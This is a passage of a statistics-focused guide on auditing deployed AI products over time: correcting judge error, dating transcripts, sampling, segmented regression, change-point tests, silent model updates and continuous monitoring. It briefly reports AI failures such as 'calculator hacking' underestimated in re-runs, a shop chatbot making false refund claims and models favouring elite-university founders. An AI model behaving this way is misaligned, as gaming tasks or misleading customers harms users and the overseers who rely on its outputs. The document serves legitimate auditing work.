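With Target's original prompt, o3 wrongly flagged 12.6% of the good recommendations, and with the revised prompt 11.7%:

original prompt: (24.1% − 12.6%) / (75.3% − 12.6%) = 18.3%

revised prompt: (20.3% − 11.7%) / (58.4% − 11.7%) = 18.4%

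The false improvement disappears, and both results match the share of recommendations that the human experts rated poor. They match this closely because the error rates come from the same recommendations as the measured rates. On new cases, the error rates would only be estimates, and if failures are rare, a small error in the share wrongly flagged can make the corrected rate meaningless or even negative.

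An auditor can re-score old outputs only if they were kept. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise benchmark operators to keep a control set and re-score it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, they should re-score the older models' outputs or mark those results as outdated. Zhang and Yang found that converting the old scores to the new scale instead could correct the average but leave most of the disagreement about individual cases. They suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known cases before relying on it. If the new judge differs from the old one only in strictness, converting the scores is enough. If it ranks the cases differently, the auditor has to re-score them, and if it gives nearly everything the same score, the auditor should not use it.

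## How can the sample be dated, and missing dates recovered?

The shop's auditor could date all 1,000 transcripts because the shop still had its logs. Many audits leave little more than a list of failures. An auditor can save a few facts about every examined case, including those without a failure, with little work during the audit, but some may be impossible to recover a year later.

### What to record for every case

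| Field | What it lets the auditor check |
|---|---|
| Run date and time | Whether the case came before or after the change, and whether failures had already stopped |
| Model name requested, model name returned, and host | Whether a different model or supplier explains the result |
| Product version, including system prompt, tools and filters | Whether the change had reached this customer yet |
| Full prompt and settings | Whether the input changed rather than the model |
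| User or task group | Whether the mix of cases changed |
| How the auditor selected the case | Whether one period contains more suspicious cases than the other |
| Judge version, grading instructions and judging date | Whether the judge changed rather than the model |

The host matters because the same model can behave differently on two companies' servers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what AI companies disclose about changes to the models they serve. They note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own service does not. A customer who moved to Azure might see fewer failures from the same model.

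The full prompt is worth keeping even if the auditor does not plan to reuse it. In September 2025, Facchini's software wrote every finished prompt to a file. A year later, the file proved that both runs of gpt-4.1 had used identical prompts.

### Run date and collection date

*SWE-chat* shows that the date of collection can be misleading. Its sessions come from programmers who installed a tool that saves their work with coding agents to public code repositories. The researchers' software finds these repositories and downloads all the sessions stored there. If it finds a repository in August, it may add sessions from February.

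The researchers have published two releases.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,851 | almost 18,000 |
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions from Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Agent-written code that users kept | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Turns in which users objected or interrupted | 44% | 50.2% |
| Sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code | 41% | 41% |

The September release covers January to September, so the two releases overlap and the table does not compare spring with autumn. When the researchers sorted the sessions by run date, the share in which the agent wrote almost all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, a rise that does not appear in the table's last row. Better agents may explain part of the increase in code that users kept, but the mix of agents and repositories also changed.

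The rise in objections could also come from the judge. SALT-NLP's *Dataset Card for SWE-chat*, which gives the first release's figures, lists seven categories for users' reactions, while the September paper uses four. The card has separate fields for the time of each message, the start of the session, the date of the resulting code change and the date of the last download. The time of the message is best for judging an agent's behaviour, because a long session can begin before an update and end after it. But the card has no field for the judge's version or the date it assigned its labels.

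Even perfect dates cannot recover sessions that were never recorded. If a programmer abandons everything the agent wrote, the tool never uploads the session. The recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. The researchers calculate that the true average would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero, and 51.2 if 30% were. If an update reduced the abandoned share from 30% to 10%, the recorded average could stay at 73.2 while the true average rose by almost 15 points.

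### Dating an audit that is already finished

If the list of examined cases survives, the auditor can usually look up each conversation number in the product's logs and copy the run date, model name and product version. If the list has no conversation numbers, searching the logs for the exact text of the first message often works. The auditor should check that no conversation appears twice and that the logged date is when the model replied, not when a server archived the file.

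Other records can fill some of the gaps. In 2025, Facchini's software did not store which model had answered, but the surviving code showed which models it had requested. For three of the four models, the suppliers' bills for that month matched the amount of text sent to within a few per cent. The code was the only evidence for gpt-4.1, because OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough. Abraham and Bucknall used the Internet Archive, which stores old web pages, to see what companies' documentation had contained up to a year earlier. Such pages can establish what a company announced, but they cannot confirm what it ran.

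Looking up every date may be expensive if the logs are spread over several systems. A random subset is often enough. Suppose the shop's auditor had dated only 200 of the 1,000 transcripts, chosen at random, and found that 8 came from after 1 May. The estimated share is 8/200, or 4%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for shares based on small counts, gives the 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

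With p = 0.04, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval is about 2.0% to 7.7%, or 20 to 77 of the 1,000 transcripts. (It is slightly too wide, because the auditor has already dated a fifth of the whole sample.)

This is precise enough to answer the auditor's question. If the failure rate had stayed the same, all 20 hits would fall before the change about 67% of the time with 20 later transcripts, and about 20% of the time with 77. In either case, the absence of later hits is weak evidence that the rate fell, so the auditor doesn't need to date the other 800 transcripts.

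The subset has to be random. If the auditor dates whichever transcripts are easiest to find, recent ones will probably be overrepresented. Adding the 20 hits because their dates are already known would overrepresent earlier transcripts, since all 20 come from before the change. It is better to draw the 200 from the other 980 transcripts, then multiply the share that came after the change by 980 to estimate the number of later transcripts.

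Some dates may be impossible to find. If 8 of the 200 came from after the change, 172 came from before it and 20 had no date, the later share could be anywhere from 4% (8/200) to 14% (28/200). If it were 14% and the model had not changed, the later period would have no hits only about 5% of the time. Whether the audit provides good evidence of an improvement would then depend on the 20 missing dates, so the auditor should report both ends of the range.

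### When the list is gone

Suppose another auditor examined 1,000 cases and found 20 hits, all from before the change, but kept only the hits and the total. Anywhere from 0 to 980 of the cases could have come from after the change. The failure rate before the change must have been at least 2%, because at most 1,000 cases came from that period. The later rate is unknown, and the sample may include no later cases.

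The number of conversations in each period can narrow this range, provided the auditor examined each conversation only once:

later cases ≥ the larger of (later hits) and (all cases examined − all earlier conversations)

later cases ≤ the smaller of (all later conversations) and (all cases examined − earlier hits)

If the product had only 60 conversations after the change, at most 60 of the cases came from after it. An unchanged model would produce no hits in those cases at least 29% of the time, so the audit is weak evidence of an improvement. If the product had only 700 conversations before the change, at least 300 cases came from after it. With an unchanged model, all 20 hits would come from before the change less than 1 time in 1,000, so the audit is strong evidence that the failure rate fell.

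The date the auditor finished reading, the judge's bills and the rules for deleting logs may narrow the range further. If the auditor remembers drawing the cases at random from all the logs, the sample's before-and-after split should roughly match that of the logs. This estimate relies on the auditor's memory and is not a firm bound.

If nobody knows how many cases were examined, or if the failures came from complaints, the auditor can't calculate a failure rate. The auditor can still report when the failures happened and how serious they were.

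### Choosing cases for a new audit

For example, a company might have 80,000 conversations from before a change and 20,000 from after it, but be able to judge only 1,000. The failure rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, so it was 1.7% over the whole period. This table shows several ways the company could divide its sample between the two periods. A case's weight is the number of conversations it represents, calculated by dividing the number of conversations in its period by the number of cases drawn from that period.

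| Design | Cases before / after | Weights before / after | Expected hits before / after | Overall rate without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 500 / 500 | 160 / 40 | 10 / 2.5 | 1.25% |
| In proportion to use | 800 / 200 | 100 / 100 | 16 / 1 | 1.70% |
| Extra cases after the change | 300 / 700 | 267 / 29 | 6 / 3.5 | 0.95% |

All three designs give a fair failure rate for each period without weights, as long as the auditor chooses cases at random within the period. The weights matter when the auditor combines the periods. With equal numbers, for example:

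(10 × 160 + 2.5 × 40) / 100,000 = 1.7%

Sampling in proportion to use is the simplest way to estimate how often customers encountered the failure over the whole period, but it leaves few cases from after a recent change. For comparing the periods before and after the change, a good default is to sample equal numbers of cases from each. If the failure rate had stayed at 2%, the difference between the measured rates would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.89 percentage points with equal numbers and 1.11 with proportional sampling.

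Extra sampling after the change is most useful when the auditor wants to know how low the new rate is, or has already judged many earlier cases. The shop has 960 earlier transcripts and 40 later ones. At a constant rate of 2%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points. Judging 500 more transcripts from May and June would reduce it to about 0.75 points, while judging 500 more from before May would barely reduce it.

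An auditor may also need weights within a single period. Suppose 1,000 of a period's 10,000 conversations are refund requests. The auditor judges 300 refund requests and 300 other conversations, and finds 15 hits, all among the refund requests. The unweighted rate is 15/600, or 2.5%. But each refund request in the sample represents only 3.3 conversations, while each of the others represents 30, so the failure rate for the period is:

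(15 × 1,000/300) / 10,000 = 0.5%

These weights restore the period's actual mix of cases. To compare two periods with different mixes, the auditor still has to reweight both to the same mix.

### Running the old and new versions on the same day

If the old version still exists, the auditor can run the same prompts on both versions on the same day. Both versions then have the same denominator, and no old transcripts need dating.

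A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a copy of the old version, but customers of an outside supplier can use only the models the supplier keeps available. Facchini wanted to compare four models from 2025 with their successors, but by September 2026 only gpt-4.1 was still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the host of the DeepSeek model had withdrawn it from its standard service. For those three pairs, the old model's results were a year older than the new model's.

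In the remaining pair, gpt-5.6-sol offered founders from elite universities an average of 24,987 euros more than other founders, while gpt-4.1, tested on the same day in September 2026, offered them 12,966 euros more. The difference between the models was about 12,000 euros, although it did not pass Facchini's strictest test. In 2025, gpt-4.1's gap had been 16,950 euros, so an auditor who used that older figure would have put the difference between the models at only about 8,000 euros.

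It is also best to alternate between the versions within the day. During gpt-5.6-sol's September run, the premium for elite founders rose from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half to 0.42 in the second. The rise may have been chance, as Facchini ran many such tests. But an auditor who tested one version in the morning and the other in the afternoon could mistake a change like this for a difference between the versions.

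Such a test estimates how much the new version changes the answers to a given set of prompts, not the failure rate that customers experienced. OpenAI's re-runs, for example, greatly underestimated calculator hacking. The stored model is also only part of the old product. If the shop restored its old system prompt but left a newer filter in place, it would be testing a combination that no customer ever used.

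### When the name stays the same but the model changes

Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change that a model's name can hide. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the supplier changes something around it, such as the servers, safety filters or default settings. For example, Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same underlying model but a new safety filter. In *product drift*, the supplier replaces the model behind the name or withdraws it, as when Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash to a newer model.

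Product drift is usually easier to date than version drift. Abraham and Bucknall found ten documented releases over nineteen months behind the single name "deepseek-chat". An auditor would need to have recorded both that name and the run date to look up the release in DeepSeek's notes. Version drift often leaves no such record. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that this can affect the answers, but Facchini found no document that dated such a change to gpt-4.1 between the two audits. The answers alone could not show which kind of drift had occurred.

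Recording the model name that the supplier returns helps, but it does not prove that the model stayed the same. In Facchini's 2026 runs, the returned name always matched the requested one, even for the Claude model whose results changed within five weeks. Abraham and Bucknall studied nine companies that offer their own models. All nine had dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in its published safety tests. Such verification is technically possible, at least for some models. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so an auditor can later check that the version is exactly the same.

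Facchini concludes that the result of an audit can expire without the auditor knowing. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, but the longest notice any of the suppliers promised before retiring a model was six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, the supplier gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. Some findings last longer than the model. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run of the original pitch, so an old audit could still be useful as a warning of this bias. But testing whether a new prompt had reduced the bias would require a new measurement shortly before the change, because the old audit would be a poor baseline.

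Even repeating the old measurement may not be enough. Among the founders that DeepSeek's older model chose to fund, those from elite universities received 30,435 euros more than the others. With its successor, a year later, that gap was 9,403 euros, but the gap between the shares of elite and other founders who received any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who compared only the amounts would have reported a large improvement and missed the growing gap in who was funded.

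Auditors can sometimes find out when a model changed even if the supplier doesn't announce it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. Some services also report the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team averaged them over several requests and compared the averages from two periods. They then shuffled the requests between the periods many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. In tests on models the team had altered, this method could detect a single step of additional training.

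At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months. Their findings included nine likely changes among the 14 services they tracked at one host, Fireworks. An auditor could compare the dates of these changes with the dates on which failures became rarer. The method cannot identify what changed or whether the change affected the failure in question. Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, reported the probabilities the method needs.

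## How should the time series be built and tested?

Once every transcript has a run date, the auditor can plot the failure rate over time. It is best to choose the length of the periods before looking at the hits, though looking at the denominators first does no harm. An auditor who tries weeks, months and quarters and keeps the chart with the clearest drop may be selecting a drop produced by chance.

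Long periods can hide when a change happened. On a quarterly chart, the shop's failure rate falls from 2.5% (20/800) in the first quarter to zero (0/200) in the second. The new system prompt appears to have worked because it took effect in the second quarter, but 160 of that quarter's 200 transcripts come from April, before the new prompt.

Short periods contain too few hits to give a stable rate. A daily chart would have 181 points, at least 161 of them at zero, and from May onwards the shop has less than one transcript a day. On a weekly chart, a typical January week would have about 70 transcripts and two hits, so the rate would jump around by chance alone.

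A reasonable rule is to use the shortest period that would contain about five hits at the old rate, which is about 250 cases if that rate is 2%. Monthly periods roughly meet this rule for the shop's winter transcripts, but the 40 transcripts after 1 May are too few for any period to meet it. A new period should start on the day the intervention took effect, so that no period mixes old and new behaviour.

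### What to put on the chart

The chart needs three rows on the same time axis, one each for the denominators, the hits and the failure rates. Each rate should have an interval. With the Wilson formula, the 95% interval for January (10/300) is 1.8% to 6.0%. April, May and June all have a rate of zero and would look equally good without intervals, but their intervals reach up to 2.3%, 13% and 20%.

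The auditor should also mark every known change, not only the one under study. For the shop, these would include updates to the model, the connection to the payment records, the new returns page, the end of the Christmas returns and any change of judge or log storage. A gradual release needs a shaded band rather than a line. Ideally, somebody who hasn't seen the hits lists these changes, because people tend to stop looking for other causes once they find one near the drop.

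If a change took several weeks to reach everyone, those weeks belong to neither period. Cochrane EPOC's *Analysis in EPOC reviews* (2017) advises reviewers to define such a transition phase and leave it out. Cochrane reviews medical evidence, and its EPOC group specialises in changes to how health services work.

### Segmented regression

Segmented regression fits one line to the periods before the intervention and another to the periods after it. For counts of failures, the usual model is:

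log(expected hits) = log(denominator) + a + b × t + c × X + d × (t − T₀) × X

Here t is the time since the start of the series, T₀ is the time of the intervention, and X is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. The hits in each period are assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare events. Because of the logarithms, each effect multiplies the failure rate, so a step of −0.69 halves it, whatever it was before.

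Suppose a larger product introduces a new system prompt after 12 months, and the model gives these results.

| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| log(denominator) | coefficient fixed at 1 | Twice as many cases give twice as many expected hits |
| a, starting level | −3.22 | The failure rate is 4% at the start |
| b, trend | −0.05 | The rate falls by 4.9% a month before the intervention |
| c, step | −0.69 | The rate halves at the intervention |
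| d, change of trend | 0.03 | Afterwards the rate falls by only 2.0% a month |

At the intervention, the expected rate is 2.2% without the new prompt and 1.1% with it. Six months later, the expected rates are 1.63% and 0.98%, so the estimated improvement has shrunk from 50% to 40%. EPOC suggests reporting the gap at fixed times, such as six months, because readers find a change of trend hard to interpret.

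The T₀ in the formula is easy to overlook. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a widely used tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), originally left it out and multiplied d by t alone. A corrigendum added it (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020). Without T₀, the same data in the example would give c = −1.05, which an auditor could misread as an immediate fall of 65%.

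The tutorial's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. The tutorial's monthly figures show that hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, were about 6% lower per person in 2005 than in 2004. The regression, fitted to 59 months of data, estimated a fall of 11%. The regression compared admissions after the ban with a rising trend, whereas the plain comparison assumed that admissions would otherwise have stayed level. Allowing for a trend can therefore make an intervention look more effective as well as less effective.

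Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the terms before seeing the results, based on what is known about how the intervention works. They modelled the smoking ban as a step because earlier evidence suggested that the acute effects of smoke wear off quickly. A new system prompt also suggests a step, since the model receives it in the next conversation. A retrained model that reaches users gradually suggests a slope. An auditor who tries every shape and keeps the best one is more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

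### A hospital audit of sampled records

*Evaluating the impact of incorporating clinical practice guidelines* (MacKinnon, Slayter and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit much like the shop's. In May 2017, a children's hospital in Halifax, Canada, launched a phone app with advice on prescribing antibiotics. The team drew about five patient records a week at random, for a year before the launch and a year after, and two pharmacists judged whether the first choice of drug had been the best one. They judged that it had been in 82% of the cases before the launch and 93% of those after.

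The plain difference is 11 percentage points, but the regression estimated an immediate improvement of 15.5 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 28.3. It also estimated that the trend improved by 1.2 points a month, though this could have been chance. Together, these estimates put the benefit after six months at about 22 points, twice the plain difference. Most of the extra benefit depends on assuming that prescribing would have kept getting worse without the app, and the earlier decline was small enough to be chance.

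With about 20 records a month, a monthly figure of 82% has a standard error of nearly 9 points, so the trends were hard to estimate. For this reason, MacKinnon and colleagues kept the model simple and left out any seasonal pattern. The pharmacists also knew which period each record came from, and the earlier sample had more babies with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Prescribing for sepsis was already good, so the team thought this difference had probably made the app look less effective than it was.

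### When no hits follow the change

In the shop's audit, the step c has no finite estimate because there were no hits after the change. If the expected number of hits after the change is m, the probability of finding none is e⁻ᵐ. Making c more negative lowers m and brings this probability closer to 1, so the fit keeps improving as c goes towards minus infinity. Statistical software eventually stops iterating and reports a large negative estimate with a very large standard error.

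Köll, Kosmidis and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Bias reduction as a remedy to the consequences of infinite estimates*, using 100 artificial data points and a true coefficient of −10. The ordinary method gave an estimate of −20.9 with a standard error of 2,242. The usual test, which divides the estimate by its standard error, therefore showed no evidence of an effect, although the true effect was very large.

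Dropping the step from the model is a poor solution. When Köll and colleagues dropped the variable causing the problem, the estimate for another variable rose to 1.66, although its true value was 1. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) suggests leaving out the observations that cause the problem. For the shop, that means removing May and June, which preserves the estimates for the earlier months but gives no estimate of the new prompt's effect. Resampling the data doesn't help either. *Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating functions* (2020) explains that methods such as the bootstrap start from the ordinary estimate and fail when it is infinite.

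Three kinds of method do cope with zero hits. An exact test avoids estimating the step altogether. Fisher's exact test takes the 20 hits as given and asks how often a random shuffle of them among the 1,000 transcripts would leave none in the last 40:

(960/1000) × (959/999) × … × (941/981) ≈ 0.44

A result like the shop's would therefore arise 44% of the time if the new prompt had no effect and nothing else changed. By a similar exact calculation, the later rate could be anything from zero to 3.9 times the earlier one.

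A penalised method adds a small correction that keeps the estimate finite. For a model with just one rate before and one after, the version that Köll and colleagues recommend amounts to adding half a hit to each period. The later rate becomes 0.5/40, or 1.25%, and the earlier one 20.5/960, or 2.14%. The estimated fall is 41%, but the 95% interval runs from a 96% fall to a nearly tenfold rise, so the auditor should never report the 41% without the interval.

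A Bayesian method combines the data with a prior, which states how plausible different effects seemed beforehand. Suppose the auditor considers a rise and a fall equally likely, and is 95% sure that the rate didn't change by more than a factor of about seven either way. After no hits in 40 transcripts, the probability that the rate rose drops from 50% to about 23%, and the median estimate is a fall of 44%. With a prior three times as wide on the logarithmic scale, the median estimate is a fall of nearly 90%. With so few later cases, the result depends mostly on the prior, so the auditor should report results for several priors.

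None of these calculations accounts for the early fall in the shop's failure rate. If the auditor fits a trend to the data from January to April, the fitted rate falls by about 53% a month, and the expected number of hits in the 40 later transcripts is only 0.06, even with the old prompt.

### How many periods?

Lopez Bernal and colleagues give no fixed minimum number of data points, because the number needed depends on the size of the effect, the noise in the data and how evenly the points are split before and after the intervention. A 1998 EPOC draft, *Including Interrupted Time Series (ITS) Designs in a EPOC Review*, requires only a clearly dated intervention and at least three data points before it and three after. The shop's monthly series has four before and two after, so it would not qualify.

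Switching to weeks would give the shop enough points but no more evidence, because each week after 1 May would have only four or five transcripts. To avoid this problem in simple tests of short series, the EPOC draft calls for at least 30 observations per data point, which May and June lack even as whole months. Adding older data doesn't always help either. If the product was very different two years ago, its old trend is a poor guide to what would have happened next.

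The number of periods also matters because neighbouring periods tend to resemble each other. The same users return, the same model version stays in place and the same season continues. This is called autocorrelation, and it means that each new period adds less information than it seems to. If each period has a correlation of r with the one before, n periods carry roughly as much information about the average rate as this many independent ones:

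n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With 24 months of data and a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive months, the auditor has the equivalent of 8 independent months. Ignoring this would make the standard error of the average too small by a factor of 1.7, and chance differences would too often look like real ones.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend adjusting for the season first, since that often removes most of the correlation, and then checking what remains. EPOC's preferred regression lets the error in each month depend on the error in the month before. But the auditor has to estimate the correlation from the data, which may take about 50 observations according to advice cited in the 1998 draft. The draft also recommends at least 20 points before the intervention for ARIMA models, which describe the series' regular fluctuations before testing for an effect. The shop's four earlier months are too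 few to estimate the correlation.

Hits can also cluster within a period. In a Poisson distribution, the variance of the number of hits equals the average, but a single customer who triggers the same failure ten times makes the variance larger. If the variance is four times the average, the correct standard errors are twice those from the Poisson model. Most statistical software can make this adjustment.

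### Searching for a change point

The shop's auditor can also ask when the failure rate changed, without assuming it was on 1 May. The auditor can split the six months in five places and use Fisher's test to calculate a one-sided probability for each split.

| Later period starts on | Before | After | Probability of so few later hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 10/300 | 10/700 | 0.046 |
| 1 March | 19/600 | 1/400 | 0.0005 |
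| 1 April | 20/800 | 0/200 | 0.011 |
| 1 May | 20/960 | 0/40 | 0.44 |
| 1 June | 20/985 | 0/15 | 0.74 |

The 1 May split needs no correction, because the date of the new prompt determined it. The auditor chose the 1 March split, however, because it gave the smallest probability of the five dates tried, so that probability needs correcting. The simplest correction multiplies it by five, which gives about 0.0024, still strong evidence that the failure rate was not constant. (The figure of 3 in 1,000 for the early fall used only data from January to April.)

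Multiplying by five is slightly too strict, since the splits overlap and so give similar results. With 180 possible daily splits, multiplying by 180 would be far too strict. A better method is to shuffle the 20 hits among the transcripts thousands of times, repeat the whole search each time, and count how often the best split is at least as striking as the best one in the real data. If several hits come from one customer, they are not independent, so the auditor should shuffle whole customers instead.

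The 1 April row also shows why the quarterly chart is misleading. The row's probability of 0.011 would look like good evidence for a prompt introduced in that quarter, but most of that evidence comes from the 160 April transcripts.

If each split uses its own best-fitting rates, the pattern of hits is about nine times as likely with a change on 1 March as with one on 1 April, and more than 300 times as likely as with one on 1 May. A start in early March therefore fits best, but a start a few weeks later remains possible, especially as March had one hit.

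The data also don't establish that the change was sudden. A search for a change point assumes one steady rate before the change and another after it. A failure rate that fell smoothly by about 54% a month from January to June would fit almost as well. The sudden change is only about three times as likely to produce these hits. If the decline was smooth, it would be a waste of time to look for something that happened on 1 March.

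The search is evidence that the main fall did not happen on 1 May, but it doesn't show which of the possible causes was responsible. The new prompt may still have helped, since 40 transcripts are too few to detect a further improvement on such a low rate.

### Ruling out other causes

In *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015) call the interrupted time series arguably the "next best" approach when a randomised trial is impossible, provided its assumptions hold. The hardest assumption to defend is that nothing else changed the outcome at the same time. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list several additions to the design that help defend it.

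One is a comparison series that the intervention did not affect. Suppose the shop's owner runs a second shop with the same model and the old prompt. If the failure rate there falls from 3% to 2% while the first shop's falls from 3% to 1%, the new prompt's apparent effect is:

(1%/3%) / (2%/3%) = 0.5

The new prompt would then have halved the failure rate rather than cut it by two thirds, assuming that both rates would otherwise have changed by the same proportion. Schmidt adds that the groups have to be reasonably comparable. A furniture shop, which has few returns after Christmas, would be a poor comparison for a toy shop.

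The comparison series can also be another failure in the same transcripts, such as wrong delivery dates, which a prompt about refunds should hardly affect. If both failures became less common on the same day, that would suggest a new model or a more lenient judge. But a comparison series can reveal only causes that affect both series. When the Christmas returns end, the number of false refund claims could fall without any change in the rate of wrong delivery dates. To detect that, the shop would need to compare its results with the second shop's or check its own counts of refund requests.

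Introducing the change in stages gives several tests instead of one. The shop could switch a third of its customers to the new prompt on 1 May, another third on 15 May and the rest on 1 June. If the prompt works, each group's failure rate should fall when that group switches. In the English intensive care programme, by contrast, infections had already fallen in units still waiting to join. A random order is best, because the managers who volunteer first may already be dealing with the problem in other ways.

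The shop could also withdraw the new prompt for a while. If failures return, and stop again when it restores the prompt, a coincidence becomes much less likely. But some customers would receive false refund claims during the test, and some effects don't reverse. For example, support staff who have learned to check refunds by hand may keep doing so. Withdrawing the prompt for a small random group of customers exposes fewer people and turns the test into a randomised trial.

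If the shop makes several dated changes, one time-series model can include a separate step for each. *Interrupted Time Series for Assessing the Causality of Intervention Effects* (2024) notes that the design can handle consecutive interventions with the same aim. The auditor needs enough cases between the changes to estimate each step. Two changes made on the same day share one step, and more data cannot separate their effects without a comparison group.

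### The EPOC criteria

Cochrane EPOC's *Suggested risk of bias criteria for EPOC reviews* (2017) gives seven criteria for judging an interrupted time series. Reviewers rate the risk of bias on each as low, high or unclear. The shop's audit gets mixed ratings.

| Criterion | The shop's audit |
|---|---|
| The intervention was independent of other changes | High risk, because the Christmas returns ended during the same half-year |
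| The shape of the effect was specified in advance | Low risk for a step on 1 May, high for one on 1 March, which the auditor chose after seeing the hits |
| The intervention was unlikely to affect data collection | Low risk if the auditor selected and judged all cases in the same way |
| The assessors did not know which period a case came from | Low risk if the judge received shuffled transcripts without dates |
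| Missing data are unlikely to bias the result | Unclear until somebody explains why only 40 later transcripts exist |
| The study reports all its planned outcomes | Low risk if the auditor reports every kind of failure they counted |
| There is no other source of bias | High risk, because the earlier period includes the winter and the later one does not |

EPOC gives a similar example for the last criterion, a study that compares January to June with July to December. It also tells reviewers to exclude any study that ignored trends and compared only the averages before and after, unless they can reanalyse its data. Most of the before-and-after claims an AI auditor reads would probably fail this test.

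The 1998 draft is more specific about judges. Two raters should agree in at least 90% of cases or reach a kappa of 0.8, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The two experts at Target, who disagreed on about 15% of recommendations, would have missed the 90% threshold.

Cochrane now recommends a broader tool called ROBINS-I for studies without randomisation. Reviewers begin by describing the ideal randomised trial that the study tries to imitate, as Sterne, Hernán and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study*. For the shop, this trial would assign each new conversation at random to the old or the new prompt during the same weeks. Comparison with this trial shows the audit's weaknesses, since all the conversations with the old prompt happened earlier. The original ROBINS-I was designed mainly for studies that follow groups of people, and *Extending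 ROBINS-I for the assessment of interrupted time series* describes work to adapt it.

### Monitoring a product continuously

A company that audits its product every week has a different problem, because it doesn't know in advance when the failure rate might change. An ordinary test repeated every week would sooner or later mistake a chance bad week for a real change. Cumulative-sum monitoring, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time and raises an alarm only when the total passes a limit. A simple version for detecting a rise is:

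new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's hits − allowance)

Suppose the company checks 100 cases a week, its normal failure rate is 0.5%, and it wants to notice a rise to 2%. It could use an allowance of 1 hit a week and an alarm limit of 4. If the weekly hits are 0, 1, 0, 2, 3, 1 and 2, the totals are 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, so the alarm comes in week seven. The total was last at zero in week three, which suggests that the rise began in week four. If the rate stayed at 0.5%, these settings would produce a false alarm about once in 12 years on average. A rise to 2% would take four to five weeks to detect. If the number of cases varies, the allowance should be 1% of each week's cases.

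The company may not know its normal rate exactly. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a version for hospital models that keeps re-estimating the normal behaviour from past data. For each possible starting date, it adds up the deviations since then. It compares the largest sum with a limit that allows for having searched across many dates. They tried it on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. When they left the model unchanged, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they retrained the model continually, its predictions stayed accurate.

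AI auditors face a selection problem that also occurs in hospital data. Doctors treat the patients a model flags as high-risk, and the treatment changes the outcome the model predicted. If the team monitors only untreated patients, it is studying an unusual group. In the shop, staff might take over conversations with angry customers, so the auditor would see only conversations with calmer customers.

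According to Feng and colleagues, monitoring the remaining cases can still be valid if either selection doesn't depend on the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, or the selection bias stays constant over time. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 5% to 3%, but the rate in the conversations the auditor sees is always one percentage point lower, so it falls from 4% to 2%. The estimated fall of two percentage points is right, but the proportional fall appears to be 50% instead of 40%. An auditor who assumes constant bias should therefore report differences in percentage points, not ratios.

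Neither assumption is safe if staff get better at spotting conversations that are about to go wrong. The failure rate in the conversations they leave to the model would then fall without any change in the model. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) lists other kinds of selection that can change over time, such as users who ask a model only about difficult cases, use it for purposes it wasn't designed for, or leave because they no longer trust it. An auditor can reduce the problem by drawing a small random sample of all conversations every week, including those that staff took over, and recording who wrote each reply.

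## How much can be said when few cases follow the change?

The shop's auditor found no false refund claims in the 40 transcripts from after 1 May. Zero divided by 40 is zero, but that does not make the model's failure rate zero. If the model still failed at its earlier rate of 2.08%, the chance of 40 transcripts without a hit would be:

(1 − 0.0208)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.43

At the March and April rate of 0.28%, the chance would be about 89%. The auditor's result would not be surprising at either rate, so the auditor needs to work out how high the rate would have to be to make it surprising.

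### The upper limit and the rule of three

If the later failure rate is p, the chance that all n transcripts are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor raises p until this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 40 transcripts contain no false refund claims, the upper limit on the rate of such claims is 7.2% at 95% confidence. Any higher rate would produce 40 clean transcripts less than 5% of the time. The limit is more than three times the old rate, so the new prompt may have stopped the false claims, or they may have become three times as common.

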